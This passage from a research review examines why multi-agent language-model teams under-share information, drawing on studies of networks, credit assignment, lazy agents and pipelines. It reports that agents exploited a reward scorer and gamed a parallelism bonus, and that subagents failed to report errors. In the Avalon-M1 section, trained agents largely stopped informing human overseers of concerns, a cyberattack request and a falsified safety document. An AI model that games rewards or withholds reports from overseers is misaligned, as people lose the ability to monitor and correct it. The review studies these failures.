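In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari varied the network between agents without changing the payoffs. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, played 20 rounds of six games, for a total of 1,080 episodes. Each agent always saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The experimenters added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions.

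In the public-goods game, the pool was multiplied by five, so each contributed token returned half a token to its contributor and five tokens to the group as a whole. Total welfare, with later rounds weighted slightly less, was highest at 9,299 when agents had no links and could not see one another's choices. It was 5,514 when every agent could see all the others' choices. Under the payoff formula, these totals correspond to contributions of about 66% and 29% of the agents' tokens.

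The network models can't explain this drop, because an observation link doesn't change what agents gain from each other's contributions, and the self-interested choice is to contribute zero with or without the link. The agents were imitating each other. When the peers an agent observed had contributed one more token in the previous round, the agent contributed about 0.4 tokens more than it otherwise would have. Imitation makes efforts behave like strategic complements even when the payoffs don't make them complements, so an engineer who inferred the payoffs from the agents' reactions would get them wrong.

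More observation also lowered welfare in a second public-goods game, where the group had to reach a threshold, and in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. It raised welfare in a game about guessing a sum and in the game described at the start, in which agents can pay to try an option of unknown value. In that last game, welfare rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all of them, out of a possible total of about 2,053. Ilami and Heydari conclude that observation spreads whatever behaviour is already common, and so helps when that behaviour is good for the group.

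Other experiments suggest that whether visibility raises or lowers contributions depends on the model and the setting. Hu and colleagues found that showing each agent's contribution, instead of only the average, slowed the decline in contributions about as much as adding one unconditional contributor. Ilami and Heydari used a single small model, so their result is evidence that visibility can reduce contributions, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

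Welfare also depended on who observed whom. In the public-goods game, with 40 links in each network, welfare was 8,870 in a network with hubs, 8,761 when every agent had the same number of links, and 6,189 in a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a narrow connection. The barbell was also the worst network in the threshold and bar games. Within a cluster, low contributions could reinforce one another with little outside influence.

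These results are totals for whole groups. The appendix compares networks and measures how agents react to the peers they observe, but it does not report whether a hub contributed more or less than other agents. Even that comparison would not directly test the models' predictions, because the hub is central in a network of who observes whom and the predictions depend on who benefits from whom.

### Position in the network

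*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of network position. Fifty agents, all running the small model LLaMA 3.2 3B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Qiu gave every agent a Myers-Briggs personality type and, in a network with a few highly connected hubs, changed only the personalities of the five best-connected agents.

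Cooperation averaged 67.5% when the hubs had a warm, sociable personality, 43.8% when personalities were random, and 28.0% when the hubs had a commanding, goal-driven personality. The three conditions ranked in the same order in two other random networks and in networks of 100 and 300 agents, though the size of the effect varied.

The result comes closer to answering the key-player question than the question of who contributes too little. It shows that the behaviour of well-connected agents affects the total more, partly because a hub takes part in many more of the games. It does not show that a hub position makes an agent more or less cooperative, since Qiu assigned the hubs' personalities and reports cooperation for the network as a whole.

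The personalities also affected cooperation far more than the network's structure did. Cooperation differed by 11 percentage points between a regular network (47.8%) and the most heavily rewired one (36.7%). It fell to 7% when pairs of agents played without any personality in their prompts. In a working pipeline, a few words in a role description could likewise affect cooperation more than an agent's position does.

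Economists tested the models with people by regressing contributions on centrality, but researchers did not do this in any of these experiments with agents. They could easily run the test by giving identical agents the payoffs of the 2006 game, assigning them to positions at random and measuring whether effort rises with the equilibrium prediction as steeply as it did for people.

Teo's account suggests that agents' effort in the test might depend on position less than the model predicts, as people's did, because an agent that reasons to a fixed depth counts only short walks through the network. For example, suppose level 0 means doing nothing. In the star with a hub and three leaves, a level-1 agent would choose an effort of 1 in every position. A level-2 agent would choose 1.6 as the hub and 1.2 as a leaf, compared with 1.82 and 1.36 in equilibrium.

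A one-way chain would be a more demanding test than the star. The agents at the two ends each have one link, but in equilibrium the last one works harder than the first. Language-model agents that only counted their links would make the same effort at both ends. To test for under-sharing, the experiment would also have to give each agent a fixed budget to divide between its own task and information for others, as the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game does, but in a network where some agents have more dependants than others.

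## Evidence from agents trained together on one reward

In most of the experiments above, the models' weights stayed fixed and the prompt stated the payoffs. In training, by contrast, the reward changes an agent's weights whether or not the agent reads about it. When every agent receives the full team reward, none has a private reason to withhold information. If such agents still share too little, the cause must be either a bad equilibrium, like the one where agents stay silent because others ignore messages and ignore messages because others stay silent, or a problem in the learning process.

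### How one score teaches several agents

Most developers train teams of language models with policy-gradient methods. According to Zhang's survey, the default in most multi-agent work is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and each run's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes every token in an above-average run slightly more likely and every token in a below-average run slightly less likely. When each agent receives a copy of the team reward, all agents in a run get the same advantage, regardless of how much each contributed.

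Agents in the 2006 game settle at the Nash equilibrium if each adjusts its effort to raise its own payoff, and at the efficient effort levels if each adjusts its effort to raise the group's total payoff. When each agent receives a copy of the group's reward, it adjusts, on average, in the direction that raises the total, as long as its updates reflect its own effect on that total.

A single run is a poor guide to that effect. Suppose $n$ agents each write a useful note in half of their runs, independently of one another, and each note adds 1 to the team's score. An agent's own note makes a difference of 1. Its teammates' notes meanwhile move the score up and down with a variance of $(n-1)/4$, so the ratio of signal to noise in one run is

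$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{n-1}} .$$

The learner in effect compares the average score of runs with the agent's note to that of runs without it. Over $m$ runs, the standard error of this comparison is about $\sqrt{(n-1)/m}$. For the note's effect to be four times the standard error, $m$ has to be $16(n-1)$.

| Agents | Signal divided by noise, one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
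| 2 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 64 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 128 |
| 101 | 0.20 | 1,600 |

Dividing the score among the agents would not change these figures, because it shrinks signal and noise equally.

*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also derives that noise in an agent's learning signal grows roughly in proportion to team size. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured this noise in a game where agents choose among congested resources and share the cost. The variance of an agent's learning signal was 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500. In a simulated cloud-computing task, two standard methods did as well as Yang and Liu's with two agents. With ten agents, the standard methods scored about −29 and theirs scored −9.7, where closer to zero is better. Their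 method uses an engineering model of the system to work out how each agent should adjust its actions, and nobody has an equivalent model of a good research report.

Team rewards that require everyone to succeed cause a different problem. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a toy example in which the variance falls as agents are added, but the chance that an update points in the right direction falls exponentially. If nine agents each do their part half the time and the team scores only when all nine do, on average 511 of every 512 runs earn nothing, so the agents have very little to learn from.

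Noise slows learning, so agents stay close to the behaviour they started with rather than being pushed towards silence. Suppose that in the star network the hub's note adds 3 to the score, because three leaves can use it, and a leaf's note adds 1. By the same calculation, a leaf needs about 33 times as many runs as the hub to get an equally clear signal. If all four agents start out sharing little, the hub should learn to share first and the leaves should under-share for longer. By contrast, the network models with private costs predict the largest shortfall at the hub.

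### Lazy agents before language models

The term "lazy agent" comes from work with small neural networks in simple games. Sunehag and colleagues used it in 2017 to describe what happened when two agents learned from one reward. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's clumsy attempts interfered and lowered the score, so the second agent learned to do nothing. Doing nothing was best for the team at that point because the second agent could do so little, but it also kept that agent from improving.

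They proposed value decomposition, which represents the team's expected score as a sum with one term per agent, so that each agent can learn from its own term. Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual baseline instead compares the team's result with the average result if only this agent had acted differently. In the notes example, an exact baseline would subtract everything the teammates contributed and leave the agent's own 1. In practice, the learner must estimate the baseline from the same shared scores, and Yang and Liu point out that the noise in these methods still grows with team size.

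### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lazy agents in a team of language models. The team was ReMA, in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A planner (the "meta-thinking agent") breaks the problem down, comments on progress and decides when to finish, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both agents share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The team earns one reward for its final answer, and every turn receives the same credit.

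One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. In its first turn, the trained planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner gave a blank reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner copied out 2,520.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a turn mattered by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how far the predictions for the next turn shifted. Blocking a blank or copied turn changes these predictions very little. They compared four settings using a seven-billion-parameter model on the MATH500 benchmark.

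| Setting | MATH500 score | Influence of the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Both substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Reasoner's far below the planner's |
| Trained with ReMA, prompts against trivial replies | 75.6 | Smaller gap, but reasoner's still below its untrained level |
| Trained with the proposed method | 78.4 | Both grow during training |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 on MATH500 is a difference of three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The paper's main results also give the last score as 78.6. The masking results are better evidence. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 training steps, the team's reward also collapsed to zero.

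The reasoner gained nothing by being idle, because it received the same reward as the planner and the objective did not penalize the tokens it wrote. The same weights produced both agents' turns, so there was no second learner to leave the work to. Zhang's survey classifies lazy agents as free-riders, but free-riding requires a penalty that only the contributor bears, which this setup lacked.

An idle reasoner does not necessarily hurt the team, because the planner is the same model and can do the calculations. But the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0 over seven benchmarks when trained as a ReMA team, lower than the 55.1 it averaged when trained as a single agent.

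### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training favoured laziness because lazy runs were short. They attribute this to the formula that training maximises, which averages the contributions of all the turns in a run so that long runs do not dominate. Each turn therefore has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/6 in a six-turn run. If both runs succeed, training reinforces the opening turns of the short one three times as strongly as those of the long one. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies consistently had fewer turns than the others.

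This argument works only for successful runs. According to the paper, training penalises the shorter of two failed runs less, but the paper's theorem implies that training penalises the shorter one more. Suppose the team answers correctly half the time whether or not the reasoner does any work.

| Run | Turns | Advantage | Weight on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner idle, answer correct | 2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
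| Reasoner idle, answer wrong | 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reasoner works, answer correct | 6 | +0.5 | +0.083 |
| Reasoner works, answer wrong | 6 | −0.5 | −0.083 |

The extra reinforcement for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures cancel out, so on average training does not favour idleness. A bias towards idleness requires something more, such as successes that end sooner than failures. If idle runs took two turns when they succeeded and four when they failed, the weights would be +0.25 and −0.125, and training would favour idleness even though idleness made success no more likely. This may well have happened, but Zhang and colleagues compared turn counts only between lazy and active runs, not between successes and failures.

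The division seems to do harm. Adding it back to the finished method lowered scores on all four benchmarks tested, for example from 52.3 to 47.9 on a set of olympiad problems. But that comparison measured accuracy rather than the reasoner's influence, so it does not show how much of the laziness came from the division.

### Credit for influencing the next turn

Zhang and colleagues report that removing the division was not enough, so they also give each turn credit for its influence. They measure influence by masking the turn and checking how much the probability of the actual next turn changes. Each run shows only one continuation, so they average this change over turns from other runs that mean nearly the same thing. They include the average in the turn's advantage with a weight of 0.1. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, which would reward the turns with the least influence,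 but the reported rise in influence suggests a misprint.

More active agents also have longer exchanges, in which models tend to stick with early mistakes. The method therefore lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards restarts that make a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With all three changes, the seven-billion-parameter team averaged 58.4, compared with 55.1 for the single agent. Removing the influence credit lowered the olympiad score from 52.3 to 45.3, a larger drop than restoring the division caused.

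An agent can influence the next agent without helping, however, since a confident wrong instruction also changes what the next agent writes. Only the reward for the final answer shows whether the influence was useful, and that reward is the noisy signal the method was meant to supplement. Malenfant's CREDIT is stricter because it depends on whether information improves the team's result. Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate model that scored the quality of each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the scorer.

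### What would have predicted the idle agent?

Centrality would not have predicted which agent contributed less. Two agents that benefit equally from each other have the same Bonacich centrality, so the 2006 game gives them the same effort and the same shortfall. The substitutes game does a little better because it allows for an idle reasoner: if the planner's work fully replaces the reasoner's, any division of the work between them is an equilibrium. But that includes one where the planner does nothing, so the game doesn't predict which agent will be idle.

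The form of the loss also doesn't explain which agent fell silent, because the loss divides the planner's and the reasoner's turns by the same number. It might, however, explain why exchanges became short.

The order of turns is a better candidate explanation for the gap. The planner goes first, sees the whole problem and decides when to stop. Once it has written out a full solution, the reasoner can add something only by finding a mistake. The prompts that narrowed the gap fit this, because they told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner and told the reasoner never to reply with a blank. Zhang and colleagues varied the loss and the prompts but not the order of turns. A direct test would keep the loss the same and let the reasoner go first.

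### Training only the orchestrator

For Kimi K2.5, where Moonshot froze the subagents, Zhang's survey gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} .$$

The first term is the result of the task. The second rewards parallel work, because an untrained orchestrator may never start a subagent and so never learn that doing so helps. The orchestrator can also earn this bonus by starting subagents that do nothing useful, which the survey calls pseudo-parallelism. The third term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, leaving only the task result.

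*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar summed reward, with terms for a correct answer, valid formatting, varied and parallel calls, and efficiency. Its parallelism bonus depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. That number can be a poor measure of the benefit of running calls in parallel. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

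None of these terms rewards a subagent for what it passes on. The literature agent from the opening example would complete its subtask by returning a review, whether or not the review named the researcher's company. The orchestrator could still learn to ask for such leads if they raised the final score, but a frozen subagent would not learn to volunteer them.

Other developers do train the subagents. According to the survey, WideSeek-R1 trains a lead agent and its subagents together, while M-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each layer of the hierarchy. Dr. MAS found that ordinary GRPO became unstable with several agents and that normalising the advantage separately for each agent fixed this. The survey also describes orchestrators that send nearly all the work to one subagent because it is slightly better than the rest, so the others contribute little because they receive little work.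 When agents are rewarded directly for communication, with a judge scoring each message, they write more and longer messages to raise their scores. Of the 84 works and systems in the survey's collection, only C3 estimates an individual message's contribution by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

### An organisation trained as a whole

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained all the agents at once. A single model with 120 billion parameters played a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which shared files and a message board. Every token from every agent received the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution.

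The agents did not become lazy during training. Over 200 training steps, their average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The proportion of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the proportion in which agents reviewed teammates' work rose from 40% to 67%.

One possible reason is the amount of data. Each update used at least 3,200 runs (200 groups of 16), compared with the 128 that a team of nine needed in the simple calculation above. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 3,200 runs covered many different tasks. Uniform credit had also worked before. Zarov and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 in which game-playing agents trained only on the team reward performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

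The deadline may have helped too. A run counted only the reward earned within a time limit, which grew from two hours to just over five during training, so the team could earn more by working in parallel. Writing or reading a message took time away from other work, but that lost time lowered a score that every agent shared. So unlike a token penalty applied only to the sender, a deadline gives no agent a private reason to stay silent.

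Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Runs with very little or very heavy coordination scored below average, and the best level for large teams was 15–20%, so the largest teams, if anything, communicated too much. These results come from one training run in which the time limit and the mix of tasks also changed, so they do not isolate the effect of the copied reward.

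As training went on, the chief executive more often hired a lead engineer for software projects. The lead became the hub of its team and, like the hub in the 2006 game, did the most work, with twice as many production actions as the other specialists. Coordination made up only 6.5% of its actions, compared with 31% of theirs. But every agent could read every other agent's full record of work, and specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead's findings reached the team through its readers' effort, so its own low communication effort need not be a shortfall, even though a count of messages would identify it as the agent that under-shares.

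Training on a copied reward did not make the agents generous or trusting in general. Zarov and colleagues also tested them in games they had not trained on, which had private costs. In a public-goods game, average contributions were about half of each agent's endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and back to about half at step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. In another game, eight agents chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who chose to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the risk that others would not cooperate, but they did not mention self-interest more often.

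Sharing declined most clearly with people outside the team. In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. None did. In every run at step 50, agents reported at least one concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards they reported anything to the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a second scenario, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. The team's agents refused, but the share of runs in which one of them told the humans in charge fell from 77% to between 0% and 3%. In a third scenario, the share of engineers who reported a falsified safety document to the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then largely recovered.

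In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent still considered alerting the humans in at least 70% of runs at every stage of training. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. A shared reward gives each agent a reason to inform the others, but no reason to inform an overseer whose benefit is not part of that reward.

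## Observed information loss in working pipelines

Agents in a working pipeline usually share one goal, and their prompts mention no private payoff. Information still gets lost, and several research groups have counted how often and where. We can compare those places with the positions where network models predict that agents will under-share. The cause is harder to establish, because at least five explanations could account for an agent's failure to share information.

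| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Change that should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost: the sender saves effort or budget by staying silent | More loss when messages are long or budgets tight | Make sending cheaper, or give the sender extra budget for it |
| Narrow instructions: the prompt confines the sender to its own part | Loss of whatever the prompt does not mention | Widen the instructions and leave the budget alone |
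| Failure to see what another agent needs | The same sender leaves out useful facts and includes useless ones | Tell the sender what the receiver lacks |
| Context or software limits | Loss that depends on the length of a text or the number of steps | Raise the limit, or change what the software cuts |
| Redundancy: the agent has nothing new to add | Agents give the same answers before they communicate | Use different models, or give agents different information |

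Only a private cost would make the loss free-riding.

### What orchestrators leave out

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, then has a subagent write the code. The subagent sees only the instructions the orchestrator writes for it. In tasks with attachments, the finished program receives each file's contents in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's prompt gives this name, but the subagent has to guess it if the orchestrator leaves it out of the instructions.

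Seven models produced the 292 audited builds. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on. Of these, 24 were among the 42 builds of a compliance reviewer, a program that checks contracts against company policy. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent only that the document text was in the input. The subagent wrote code that looked under three other names, so the program never read the contract.

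Compliance reviewers built without the field name scored 0.18 on average, while the rest scored 0.44. The omission probably did not cause the whole difference, because 12 of the 18 builds that had the name came from Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. These two models never lost the name, and they generally build better programs than most of the others.

Only the orchestrator had the name, so no other agent could have failed to pass it on. The count therefore cannot test whether an agent's position in the chain matters. The loss did occur at the start of the chain, where the 2006 game predicts the largest proportional shortfall. Models in which an orchestrator splits its effort also predict that it will communicate too little.

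A private cost probably doesn't explain the omission, because the name takes only a few tokens to write. The wording of the task seems to have mattered more. When the program had to process customer calls, the task specification mentioned decoding `file_data`, and the orchestrator dropped the name in only 1 of 42 builds. The compliance specification had no section on the interface. The orchestrator's general instructions on delegation, under which the subagent would handle implementation details, may also have encouraged the omission.

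The number of losses also varied by model. Of 18 builds with attachments per model, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the name in 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose track of details over a long task. We could test this by asking the orchestrator for the field name just before it delegates. If it answers correctly but still leaves the name out, forgetting is not the cause, and the more likely problem is that it fails to infer that the subagent needs the name.

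Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the same tasks in their developers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification can write the code itself. None of the resulting programs failed to read an attachment. The researchers plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so that the subagent no longer depends on what the orchestrator repeats.

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PerspectiveGap*, studied what an orchestrator chooses to pass to its subagents, without running any subagents. They gave 33 commercial models a list of roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. In one version of the test, the model only had to list the numbers of the pieces that each role needed. Withholding a piece from a role therefore shortened the answer by only one number.

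The models still left out a great deal, including shared background that several roles needed. Depending on the team's layout, they omitted this background for 12–39% of the roles that produce work and 17–45% of the roles that review it. The rate was higher for reviewers in nine of the ten layouts. Sun and colleagues think that models give shared background to the role whose task looks most closely related to it and overlook the others.

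In the same test, the models made an average of 2.2 assignments per scenario that gave a role information it did not need. Agents that were limiting communication would omit information but have no reason to add useless information, so errors in both directions suggest that the models failed to identify what each role needed. The test scored only what the orchestrator assigned or wrote, against the researchers' own answers, so it does not show how much the omissions would have harmed the subagents' work.

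### What subagents do not report

Information can also go missing on the way back to the orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models lists of factual questions, such as when each of five books was published. Either one agent searched the web for all the answers, or an orchestrator delegated the searches to subagents. The orchestrator saw each subagent's final answer but not its searches.

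Websites often blocked the agents with a "forbidden" error. On the affected questions, a single agent answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% for an orchestrator that had to delegate and 52% for one that could choose whether to delegate. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. In one run, the orchestrator asked for growth figures from the World Bank's website. The subagent could not open the page and did not say so, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

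The gap of about 20 points has other possible causes. The single agent had one limit on searches and page visits for the whole list, so it could use fewer on easy questions and more on hard ones. Each subagent could make only two searches and open three pages. Orchestrators also distorted the questions. When GPT-5 was asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, but this didn't help answer the question about the novel.

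Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether these omissions mattered by telling subagents to report every page they could not open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, and from 43% to 51% when it could choose whether to delegate. A single GPT-5 agent reached 89%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% when it had to delegate, and from 70% to 62% when it could choose. The test used only 30 lists of questions, so both the gains and the losses could be due to chance.

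If narrow instructions had been the main problem, asking for reports should have closed much of the gap, although subagents may still have omitted some failures and the orchestrator may not have used the reports. A cleaner test would have the software add each error to the subagent's answer automatically. If accuracy then rose to the level of a single agent, the missing reports were the cause; otherwise, the separate search budgets or the distorted questions would be more likely.

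The harness, the software around a model, sometimes removes information before any agent can read it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied a system that searches records of a computer's activity for the causes of faults. Its harness cut any tool result that exceeded a fixed length. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

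Whether data reached the model depended on its position in the text. In the 742 calls whose results were truncated, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time, while a list further down in the same results reached it only 4.7% of the time. Someone reading only the agents' messages might conclude that an agent had withheld evidence when it had never received it.

A count of 554 workers (the system's subagents) is more relevant to the trade-off between production and communication. Each worker had a limited number of steps and could choose whether to hand over its findings. Of these workers, 51% stopped exactly at the limit, and 98 handed over nothing. The agent that wrote the final diagnosis could not tell whether a worker had run out of steps or had found nothing.

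We can't tell from these two counts whether the silent workers were the ones that ran out of steps. If they were, it would look like production crowded out communication, but the workers might also have planned to report at the end and mistimed it. Reserving one extra step for the report would help separate these explanations. Workers that then reported had only lacked the opportunity. If some stayed silent even with a free step, private cost would be a poor explanation, and the voluntary wording would be a better one.

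Sehgal and colleagues also tested how the cutting affected results. The system named the right culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired software and in all 15 with the old cutting rule. But with the old rule, the median number of tool calls was 68 rather than 53, and the number of computations was 32 rather than 18. The culprit in these runs was active enough to show up elsewhere too, so the agent could find it by doing more work. In a harder case, where the culprit did not stand out, the system was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired software and in none of 5 with the old rule, though these numbers are too small to rule out chance. An operator who checks only final answers could therefore miss a large loss of information, because other agents make up for it with extra work.

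### Facts that only one agent knows

In all these cases, information had to pass through a particular agent or piece of software. A group in which everyone can hear everyone else has no such bottleneck, but its members can still leave important facts unsaid. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Each member knows some facts that favour a wrong choice and something that the others do not know. The group can find the right choice only by combining these unique facts, and nobody tells the members that they have different information.

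In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave groups of language-model agents 65 tasks in which relevant information was divided among them. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a town across a bridge has hotels with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only a different agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

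The researchers also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. As a control, they tested individuals and single agents that had all the facts from the start.

| Participants | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

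In the control, where GPT-4.1 had all the facts, it did better than people, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. It did worse than people when it had to get the facts from other agents. After discussion, people reached about 64% of their full-information accuracy, while GPT-4.1 reached 32% of its own. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier and varied widely. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67% right after discussion, so newer models may do considerably better.

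The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues had the software add everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24.1%, because the summariser could not include facts that no agent had mentioned.

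A private cost of sharing does not explain the omissions well, because the agents had no budget to conserve, spoke in every round anyway, and needed only a sentence to state each unique fact. Redundancy does not fit either, since each agent had something new to add. Because every agent could hear all the others and their positions were symmetrical, the network models would predict the same effort from each agent and would not predict which facts go unshared.

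Two changes to the prompt help separate the remaining explanations. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 23% with the normal prompt, 37% when agents were told that they had different information, and 47% when they were told to share everything. The first change gives agents some information about what the others lack, and the second broadens their instructions. Both raised accuracy, so failure to see what others need and narrow instructions may each have contributed, but neither change brought accuracy close to the 73% that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts.

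A more specific procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80% on the 18 tasks without being told that the agents had different information. Part of the benefit may have come from delaying agreement. In ordinary discussions, the weaker models often agreed on the popular option before any agent had mentioned the facts against it.

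### When no agent checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied information that no team member has yet. One manager and eight coders, all running the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager split the work into eight modules. The coders had no direct links to one another, so the team was a star network with the manager as its hub.

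The task was to produce a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with these patients, so every team had to trade safety, scored as the share of sepsis cases caught, against savings.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't use a model's gap on one task to predict its gap on another.

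Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. This can happen at the discovery stage, when no agent runs the complete program on real data, so the team never learns that the program misses patients. It can also happen at the action stage, when an agent sees the failure but ignores it, explains it away or leaves it to a colleague because the failure is outside its own module. Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

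The researchers organised the team in several ways and estimated how much of each gain in safety came with more testing, discovery and fixing. The table combines results from all five models and compares each arrangement with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (points) | Gain not explained by testing, discovery and fixing (points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
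| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, so it had a reason to test the whole program and the authority to change any file to fix what it found. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, barely changed how often teams tested, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules. The two measures worked in different ways, which may be why combining them was the most reliable option.

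The group chat let coders ask about interfaces and raise problems, but it did not make anyone responsible for looking for problems. It partly helped with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but its average gain across all five models was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably close the gap either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system's safety.

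The estimates of what explains the gains are less certain than the gains themselves. The experimenters assigned the arrangements but did not control which teams tested, so teams that tested may have differed in other ways. A language model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and had access to how safe each program had turned out to be. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but the outcomes could still have influenced them. On the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

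Narrow instructions could have caused the gap, since each coder had a single module to write, but widening them was not enough to close it. In another arrangement, every coder was made personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and instructed to fix any problem it saw, in any module. The gap remained, although giving this responsibility to one lead coder often closed it. The coders may have expected one another to act, or the lead may have done better because it had time set aside for the complete program.

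Testing may also have a private downside, because it uses steps that a coder could spend on its own module. But in Bramoullé and Kranton's game of substitutes, a team in which nobody tests would not be in equilibrium. The same model usually did test when it worked alone, which suggests that the benefit of testing exceeded the effort. It is easier to explain why a team runs no test if each agent wrongly expects another to run one, or does not treat testing as part of its job.

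An experiment could vary how many of the eight coders are responsible for the whole system while keeping the wording and the time for testing constant. If each responsible coder tests less as their number grows, they are relying on one another. If they test more only when given extra steps for it, the burden of testing is the better explanation. If neither change matters but a single sentence in the prompt does, the original instructions were too narrow.

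### Group size, redundancy and effort

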